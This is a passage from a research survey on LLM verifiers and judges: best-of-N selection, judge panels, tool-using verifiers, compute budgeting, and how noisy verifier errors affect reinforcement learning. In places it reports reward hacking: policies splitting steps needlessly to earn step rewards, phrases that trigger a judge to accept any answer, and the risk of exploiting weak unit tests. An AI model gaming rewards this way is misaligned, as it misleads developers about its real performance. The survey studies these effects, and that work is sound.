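Guiding the search with judges also took a lot of computation. Most judges compared candidates in pairs, so ranking ten partial answers took 45 comparisons at each of up to ten steps. Giving the judges completed versions of the partial answers helped seven of the ten judges in mathematics but only five in code. All ten date from 2024, so these results may not hold for the reasoning judges that came later.

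### Critique and revision

Revision tries to repair a finished answer. In JETTS, a judge criticised the policy's default answer, the policy revised it up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version. No judge's critiques beat the better of two simpler options, keeping the default answer or choosing among ten separate samples. The judges' average results ranged from 94% to almost 100% of the better option's. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions and found judges praising wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticising the style of correct ones, which sometimes led the policy to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

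Training the policy to revise works better. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy rose over successive revisions, even past the four it had trained on. But it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, because its training had never included a correct answer to leave unchanged. They therefore used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the attempts, and a sequence of revisions then narrowly beat the same number of separate samples.

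Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, argue that training a policy on such sequences so that it can do without a verifier wastes compute. They compared imitating successful solutions with learning from rewards, and measured how often a policy succeeds and how much of its token budget is left when it does. With a budget of H tokens and n training examples, imitation can fall short of a good expert by an amount proportional to H/√n. For a simple reward-based method, the shortfall is at most proportional to H/n. If both the budget and the data grow 16-fold, the first shortfall quadruples, while the upper limit on the second stays the same.

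The proof assumes that correct solutions vary widely in length and that the policy has a reasonable chance of producing a better one than average. An imitator then has to copy long solutions as well as short ones, whereas a reward shows which are better. In experiments on MATH, best-of-N with a trained verifier needed an eighth as many tokens as a policy trained on revision sequences. Imitation did better on problems where correct solutions varied little. The verifier judged only whole answers, and Setlur and colleagues leave open whether scoring steps would do better.

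### Agents whose steps are scored as they act

Agents act by using tools, for example to run code or search the web. For data-analysis agents, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) counts the agent's reasoning, its action and the result together as one step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action, unlike a step in mathematics, is often not clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its value from the task's final outcome. Search is also harder when actions have lasting effects. A system can try another branch after changing code by restoring the folder, but it can't undo sending an email.

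Some recent methods do not need step labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a score for each step from a signal already present in an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The score needs no task-specific training, and it beat existing reward models at choosing among attempts and at finding the step where a run went wrong. These results do not show whether scoring steps works better than checking the final result.

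Other methods use step scores to train the agent. After each search, *OASES* (2026) has a search agent answer the question using what it has found so far. A scoring function grades these provisional answers, and the method converts the grades into a reward for each search, alongside the reward for the final answer. *ARCO* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each step and score the step, and updates this model together with the agent. Models can also exploit step rewards. In *ScalePRM* (2025), they learned to split simple operations into needless steps.

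## Dividing compute between producing answers and checking them

Every check uses compute that could have produced another answer, so a fair comparison of selection methods has to count both. For a model that writes S answers to a problem and checks each one V times, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the cost as

C = S × (1 + λV)

One unit is the compute needed to write one answer, and λ is the length of a check relative to an answer. The fine-tuned verifier wrote checks about twice as long as the answers, so λ was 2. Fifty-one units are then enough for 51 unchecked answers, 17 answers with one check each, or three answers with eight checks each.

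### Checking against voting at equal cost

A system that generates 51 answers and checks none of them can still choose one by majority vote. Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting with a generative verifier that returned the answer with the best average verdict. With 32 checks per answer, the verifier matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many answers, but it used eight times as much compute, including the checks.

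| Policy and benchmark | Compute to match the vote | Reported gain over the vote | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The tests used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so most of these gains amount to only a few more correct answers. Checking helped mainly at large compute budgets, because voting stopped improving after about 128 answers. It also helped more on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

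A better verifier makes checking worthwhile at a smaller compute budget. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier needed up to 16 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as the same model given only a prompt. Checks that use less compute should have a similar effect. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues trained a verifier that switches between quick and slow checking, using reinforcement learning to make the quick mode more reliable.

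The comparison may understate the value of verifiers, since the system ignored how often each answer appeared. A vote weighted by the verifier's scores would use both the scores and the answer counts. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers. Two software patches that fix the same bug rarely look alike, so a system that writes patches usually needs some kind of verifier.

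### Repeated calls and panels of judges

The simplest way to use more compute for checking is to run a judge several times, or run several judges, and accept an answer if most of the verdicts are positive. In the earlier task, 5% of answers are correct and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, so the precision ceiling is 32% with one call. If the calls made independent mistakes, the ceiling would rise to 65% with a majority vote of three calls and 98% with a majority vote of nine.

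Repeated calls to a real judge tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability q that a single call accepts it. A majority of nine calls accepts an answer with q = 0.75 about 95% of the time, and one with q = 0.25 about 5% of the time. Voting therefore makes each answer's more likely verdict even more likely, so it rejects more of the wrong answers that most calls reject but also accepts more of those that most calls accept.

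Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. Using k calls instead of one lowers the precision ceiling on a task exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

A majority vote over repeated verifier calls lowers the accuracy ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct, only if it raises acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones. Suppose 40% of answers are correct, and let q be the probability that one call accepts a given answer. If 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05, one call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority of very many calls accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting doesn't change how many of them are accepted, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead has q = 0.6, a large majority vote accepts all of them, and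 the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers are accepted.

Iyengar measured this with eight LLM judges and answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each call went to one of the judges at random.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 0.507 to 0.534 (×1.05) | ×0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 0.931 to 0.955 (×1.03) | ×1.07 |
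| Questions with a lower ceiling | 61% | – |
| Questions with a higher ceiling | – | 86% |
| Change in success, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 with 4, 16 and 64 answers |

On MATH-500, the pooled figures barely meet the condition for a lower ceiling. The average ceiling across questions was about 0.72 with either one call or nine, so the extra calls had practically no effect on it. On GPQA, most wrong answers passed fewer than half of the calls, and voting removed many of them.

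The difference comes from errors the judges share. Many of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled most of the judges, and asking the same judges again cannot correct a mistake that most of them make. A small error in an otherwise fluent solution could easily mislead several models trained on similar text. These results cover only one policy and one set of judges, so other judges might perform differently on the same questions.

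Judges' average error rates are a poor predictor of how much a panel will help. On GPQA, judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. A forecast that averaged the rates over all questions predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 answers, about twice the actual gain, while a forecast that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6 points.

### Giving better judges more weight

A panel can also give some verdicts more weight than others. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built Weaver from 33 reward models and LLM judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The individual verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. With plenty of labelled answers, learned weights beat a plain average of the scores by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, ordinary ways to learn the weights did much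 worse, so Weaver estimates each verifier's error rates mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

The method turns each verifier's output into an accept or reject vote. It assumes that, among correct answers and among wrong answers, the verifiers err independently. For any two verifiers i and j, this implies

(share both accept) − (share i accepts) × (share j accepts) = p(1 − p) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

where p is the share of answers that are correct and J is Youden's index. The left side needs no labels, and a small labelled sample gives p. Three verifiers provide three such equations, which is enough to find all three values of J if each verifier does better than chance. Weaver fits the error rates of all its verifiers together.

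It then uses those rates to combine the votes. An acceptance from a strong verifier, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9. For a weak verifier, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, an acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and a rejection multiplies them by 0.8. It takes about ten rejections from weak verifiers like this to cancel one acceptance from the strong one.

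The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 answers per question for every method except the first.

| Selection method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Reward model with the best benchmark score | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
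| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, averaging ten reward models without weights was worse than not selecting at all. But the size of Weaver's advantage there is uncertain. In Iyengar's test on a larger set of GPQA questions, only about 43% of the answers with the highest Weaver scores were correct, compared with 72.1% on GPQA Diamond. The two tests used different questions and versions of Llama, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by the share of correct answers and fitting separate weights for each group. Those shares aren't known for new questions, so if the 72.1% depends on that step, it overstates how well Weaver would do on them.

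Shared blind spots also affect Weaver, because verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often and its equation treats that agreement as a sign of accuracy. Adding up to 15 verifiers improved on the best single one by up to 8.5%, but each additional verifier helped less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

Running Weaver's full panel of verifiers on 100 answers took 35.35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). A 400-million-parameter model trained to predict Weaver's combined score reduced this by about 97%, to 1.01 exaFLOPs, and kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance on GPQA Diamond.

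### Finer scores and separate criteria

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 often gives two of them the same number. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026) gets more information from the same call by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score:

score = Σ P(v) × v

If a judge puts 60% probability on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, ordinary scoring takes the most likely score, 4, while the expected score is the probability-weighted average, 4.4. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, ordinary scores tied for 26.7% of pairs and expected scores never tied.

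In one example, the judge made 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Breaking ties at random would have made it right about 56 times. Expected scores were right 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. But the 20-point expected scores favored the incorrect attempt 23 times, which the whole-number scores never did. The coarser scores may be safer if a developer can send tied pairs to a more reliable checker.

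Across many pairs of attempts, increasing the number of score levels from one to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations rather than using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The method can also score three criteria separately: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. Averaging these scores gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

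Averaging K evaluations reduces their random variation but, as with majority voting, leaves any consistent bias unchanged. Expected scores improve accuracy with less compute than averaging, as one evaluation with them was about as accurate as an average of 16 ordinary scores.

When the method selected one of five GPT-5.5 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among patches from three different models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the strongest model alone and 84.4% for perfect selection. The method therefore missed most of the possible gain on both benchmarks, even with eight evaluations on each of three criteria for every comparison.

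To limit the number of comparisons, the method runs a tournament:

1. It arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in each position of the prompt.
2. It takes the few attempts with the best results as reference points.
3. It compares every other attempt with these, and these with one another, then returns the attempt with the best average result.

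With 20 attempts and three reference points, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

### Verifiers that gather evidence

A judge that only reads an agent's record can't tell whether a file contains what the agent reported. A verifier with tools can open the file, run the program or try inputs the agent never tested. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system and compares it with LLM-as-a-Verifier.

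The older method was used to score attempts on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the two highest scores on a task was 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. The paper argues that rankings based on such small differences are fragile.

The clustering of the 180 scores near 0.5 is by itself weak evidence that the judge is unreliable. LLM-as-a-Verifier's formula turns a difference of 0.2 between two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a preference of only 0.55, and the largest possible difference into 0.73. If the 180 scores are averages of such preferences, as their range suggests, many would be near 0.5 even with a reliable judge. The verifier model in this test also did not provide token probabilities, so Sun and colleagues had to use whole-number scores from its text.

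Their own system divides the work among six roles, all played by language models, under the control of an ordinary program:

1. One model turns the agent's record into a list of claims.
2. Another writes down what has to be true for each claim to hold. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files, so the agent cannot lower the standard.
3. A critic looks for missing or excessively strict requirements.
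4. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it, and review whether the result settles the matter.
5. The program combines the results into a verdict, from verified down to refuted. A crashed or unavailable check never counts in the attempt's favour.

On the 36 mixed tasks, this system selected a passing attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model. The older method's best published result on these attempts, which used a different model and token probabilities, corresponds to about 28, so the new system's advantage over it is only about two tasks. The scoring also counts a task as a success if a passing attempt ties for first place.

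Producing one attempt took about three minutes and cost $0.02, whereas checking it took tens of minutes. LLM-as-a-Verifier needed about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds. Sun and colleagues did not test whether using the same compute for more attempts or more judge calls would have worked as well.

Verifiers with tools still make some errors. In two of the six failures, the verifier accepted a wrong result after checking it against files that the agent had produced. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only passing attempt. The remaining two tasks needed checks that it could not run. Switching the verifier to another model fixed some mistakes, but both models accepted the same wrong result after checking it against the agent's own files, and both read the same requirement too literally.

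Tools can also help a verifier expose errors in the benchmark. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The benchmark accepted an attempt that worked on ordinary random matrices. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which rounding error made the program break the task's stated condition. The selection test uses the benchmark as its gold judge, so it counts rejecting this attempt as a mistake.

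The same system can check an agent's claims while it works and return any counterexamples. With these checks, the agent solved 73 of 87 tasks on Terminal-Bench, up from 63, and 11 of 12 on a sample of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, up from 8. The agent ran only once per task with the checks and once without. The checks also made the runs about ten times longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

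### Rules for dividing a budget

Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best split between answers and checks as the budget grows. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, they found

best number of answers ∝ C^0.57

best number of checks per answer ∝ C^0.39

Under the fitted rule, a developer with ten times the budget should produce about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each. For the other models tested, the best number of answers also grew faster than the best number of checks per answer. But a rule fitted to one verifier doesn't show whether another verifier will repeat the same mistakes when it checks an answer several times.

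Iyengar proposes measuring this on a small pilot. The planner, called SPLIT, works as follows:

1. The developer collects about 32 answers to each of a set of questions, labels them as correct or wrong, and records the verifier's verdicts.
2. SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between questions, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly errors coincide.
3. It predicts the success rate of each affordable combination of models, answers and checks, then picks the best.

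The test used half of the questions for the pilot and the other half for evaluation. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best choice in hindsight when a judge call used as much compute as generating an answer.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
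| Always nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using nine calls per answer was the worst rule, even on GPQA, where nine calls beat one when the number of answers was fixed. At nine calls per answer, a budget of 16 units covers only one answer. The exponents did as well as SPLIT on MATH-500. In a separate test with several policies to choose from, they lost about 12 points on MATH, mainly because Iyengar had paired them with the strongest policy, which needed more compute than the smallest budgets allowed.

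SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because an error that affects every option equally does not change their ranking. In the MATH test, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, yet its choices fell only 0.54 points short of the best. However, the pilot must resemble later use. If the policy changes, the developer would have to measure the error rates again, because the new policy may make mistakes that the verifier misses more often.

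Sometimes it is best not to check answers at all. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering an agent's only attempt cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Across budgets of 1 to 16 attempts, always using that filter scored 2.6 percentage points below the best threshold for each budget, while SPLIT scored 0.3 points below it. With 16 attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch resolved 4.4 percentage points more of the issues than the best threshold Iyengar tried. The verifier's scores contained useful information that accept-or-reject verdicts discarded.

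A developer also has to divide attempts among problems. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that giving the hardest problems the most attempts can waste most of those attempts. The next attempt is most useful on problems of intermediate difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes right after k failures is p(1 − p)ᵏ. For k = 15, this is about 2.4% for a problem with p = 0.06, but only 0.1% for one with p = 0.001 and almost zero for one with p = 0.9.

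With a reliable verifier, the system can stop working on a problem once the verifier accepts an answer and move on to the others. Bae used a related model's past success rates to decide which unsolved problem to try next. This solved 27% of the hardest set of problems, compared with 14% when the system tried the unsolved problems in turn. The gain almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. At that error rate, if each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being correct, about five in six accepted answers would be wrong, even if the verifier accepted every correct one.

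## How random verifier errors affect reinforcement learning

In training, a verifier's mistakes change the policy. Random mistakes partly cancel out over the millions of verdicts in a run, so a policy may still improve under a verifier that errs often. Whether it improves depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

### How often verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Across four configurations, widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically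 identical to the key.

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction and accept wrong solutions, because a few tests rarely cover every case. LLM verifiers also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, when language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

The table gives the error rates of three verifiers. The last column is the precision ceiling for best-of-N on a question that the policy answers correctly 30% of the time.

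| Verifier | FNR | FPR | J | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| LLM verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 52% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 93% |

Gupta and Joshi report the first two sets of rates, which come from MATH-500. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report the third in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They counted any positive score as an acceptance and measured the errors on school mathematics answers, half of which they had made wrong by changing numbers. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these altered numbers, so the reward model's FPR in training could be higher than 2%.

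The LLM verifier and the reward model have similar values of J but very different ceilings. The direction of training depends on J.

### Why J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how verifier errors affect GRPO. Their model treats each question separately and assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the argument runs as follows:

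1. The verifier accepts a share s = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of the answers. This is also the average reward.
2. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(s(1 − s)).
3. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. A correct answer therefore has an expected advantage of (TPR − s)/σ, and a wrong one has (FPR − s)/σ.
4. The difference between the two is (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ.

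With the LLM verifier above and p = 0.3, s is 0.49 and σ is 0.50. Correct answers have an average advantage of +0.70 and wrong answers have −0.30, a difference of 1.0. A perfect verifier would give a difference of 2.2.

In the model, p then changes at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If J is above 0, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, p does not tend to rise or fall, and if J is below 0, p falls towards 0. Learning is slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and it cannot start if p is exactly 0.

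Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, training with a noisy verifier should eventually reach the same accuracy as training with a perfect one, but more slowly. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

That estimate ignores how errors change σ. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors multiply GRPO's expected update by J × √(p(1 − p))/σ. The table shows this factor for the same three verifiers, where 100% means no loss.

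| Verifier | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| LLM verifier | 23% | 46% | 46% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 59% | 68% | 47% |

False acceptances do the most damage on hard questions, where many answers are wrong. On a question with p = 0.05, the LLM verifier preserves less than a quarter of the learning signal, even though its J is 0.5. On an easy question, it does about as well as the reward model.

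### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as correct and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
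| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely moved when it was 0 and collapsed when it was negative, which supports the prediction about the sign of J. The runs do not test the claim that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged, because they ended long before the noisy policies could have caught up with the clean one.

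At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula explains why, since J/σ at the starting accuracy is 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. The formula also implies that the order reverses on questions the policy gets right more than half the time, so false positives may not be the more harmful error for a strong policy on easy questions.

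At J = −0.1, the policy collapsed much faster than the formula predicts for a signal only about a fifteenth as strong as with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer answers that ran over the length limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of 0, which could have pushed J down further.

Some policies tolerate even more noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions were always rewarded and correct ones never were, giving an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. Much of that rise probably came from learning to present answers in the required form, since Qwen models specialised in mathematics score around 50% before any reinforcement learning. With 50%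 of questions flipped, the policy did not learn, as expected when J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theoretical model predicts slower learning.

The damage from random errors also depends on how they are spread across groups of answers to the same problem. In work by Plesner and colleagues, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that many groups contain only wrong answers. If the verifier flips every reward in such a group, the rewards are still equal and the group produces no update. If it accepts just one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.6. With 10% of individual rewards flipped, 57% of all-wrong groups of eight would contain at least one such error. The resulting updates point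 in random directions, so they make training noisier without consistently favouring any particular mistake.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses, up to 30.7 points, and wide differences between models. With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points on MATH, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. Their training setup may partly explain these results. They trained for a fixed ten passes through the data, so a policy that learned slowly could not catch up. They also left out *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. In a short test on Llama-3.2-1B, adding standard clipping raised accuracy under mild noise from 51.3% to 57.0%.

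The third difference is a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which the policy settles, because a weaker reward offsets less of the penalty's pull towards the original policy. But this effect should have been tiny in their experiments. Most of their runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. For a single question, the policy then settles where its odds of a correct answer are exp(J/β) times the original odds, where β is the weight of the penalty. They set β to 0.01, so even a J of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The fixed training length and the lack of clipping are more plausible causes of the large losses.

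Noise can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure, an effect that the analysis of J does not predict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, but stayed at 73.9% when the model was trained with clean rewards.

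J is also a less reliable guide with real verifiers. Cai and colleagues tested four policies, and a rule checker gave better average results than an LLM judge for all four, as the J values above suggest. But the LLM judge lowered one policy's accuracy from 12.6% at the start to 8.7%, which random errors with a positive J should not do. El Mansouri and colleagues compared AceMath-7B-RM with a second reward model whose J was only 0.46. The second model produced the better policy with both Llama-3.2-1B (64.0% to 52.5%) and Qwen3-0.6B (72.6% to 70.9%). Either the measured error rates were wrong for the policies' own answers, or the errors were not random.

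### Errors that repeat without being exploited

Many real errors are systematic. Some, such as wrong entries in an answer key, misgrade the same question in the same way every time, but the policy can't exploit them across questions. The most dangerous are those that a policy learns to trigger, such as a phrase that makes a judge accept any answer.

Gupta and Joshi summarise a study in which Zhu and Kang replaced entries in an answer key with wrong answers that the model itself had given. This does more harm than using arbitrary wrong answers. When the model never gives the answer in the key, all its attempts at that problem earn 0 and have no effect on training. But when the key contains the model's most common mistake, training reinforces that mistake and discourages the correct answer. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average score fell by 1.5 points with 10% of entries wrong and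 by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

A study of wrong labels will underestimate the damage they do if it does not recheck them. Of the model answers that Zhu and Kang had taken to be incorrect, 16.4% turned out to be correct. They had been marked incorrect because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

Weak unit tests did much less harm in a July 2026 experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One set of runs used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task, and everything else was the same. Zhang then scored the models from both sets of runs on new tasks with the larger suites.

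The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on the new tasks, policies trained with strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with weak tests (95% upper bound: 0.75 points). Zhang had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 1.5 points as negligible.

The weak original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the larger suites, and judged about 48% to be wrong. The other failures were artefacts of the test suites. But the share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

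The analysis of J suggests why the effect is small. A weak test accepts wrong programs but seldom rejects correct ones, so J stays above 0 unless the test accepts everything. At worst, the policy learns little from a task. Zhang's result covers only small models, short tasks and 400 training steps, and a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Developers can find such gaps before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

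### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards. What Cai and colleagues call the *backward correction* uses

adjusted reward = (reward − FPR)/J

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as with a perfect verifier. But the adjusted rewards become extreme when J is small. With an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5, they are +6 and −4, which makes individual updates erratic.

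Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* needs only the FNR. It gives each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the first example. The weights of correct answers average 0 and those of wrong answers average −J. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. To estimate the FNR during training, they sent about 10% of a rule checker's rejections to a small LLM verifier and counted how many it overturned.

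Neither correction works with unmodified GRPO, because both only shift and rescale the rewards, which has no effect once GRPO standardises each group. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their weights without standardising. El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction and either switch to Dr. GRPO or estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards.

With Dr. GRPO, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but does not identify which verdicts were wrong. A higher learning rate or a weaker penalty might have a similar effect, but the experiments held both fixed. In one experiment, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K score from 59.8% to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when it was trained with clean rewards. Removing the effect of the noise cannot by itself explain why the corrected model outperformed the one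 trained with clean rewards.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The FPR was 0.2 for every format, while the FNR was 0.05 for some and 0.45 for others. Training without correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average score on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for every format. Training with the backward correction raised the average to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

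The gains with real verifiers are smaller. Cai and colleagues' full method, which also rewards answers that the rules reject but the LLM verifier accepts, beat plain rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four policies. El Mansouri and colleagues gained 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and two reward models. Another of their comparisons suggests that chance could explain much of this gain. They ran ordinary GRPO with and without the backward correction, and by their argument the two should produce identical updates, but the accuracies were 72.8% and 76.5%.

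The corrections also assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If a verifier favours a certain style, and the policy can change how often it uses that style, a bias remains even when the corrections use the exact average error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even with the true error rates, and nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy learns to trigger.

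### Gains from random rewards

If J is 0, the reward contains no information about correctness and the policy should not improve. Yet in an experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

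Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits. If an update may raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 is capped at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, even when the rewards are random. Qwen's mathematics models often reason in a style resembling code, and if that habit helps them, reinforcing it raises their scores.

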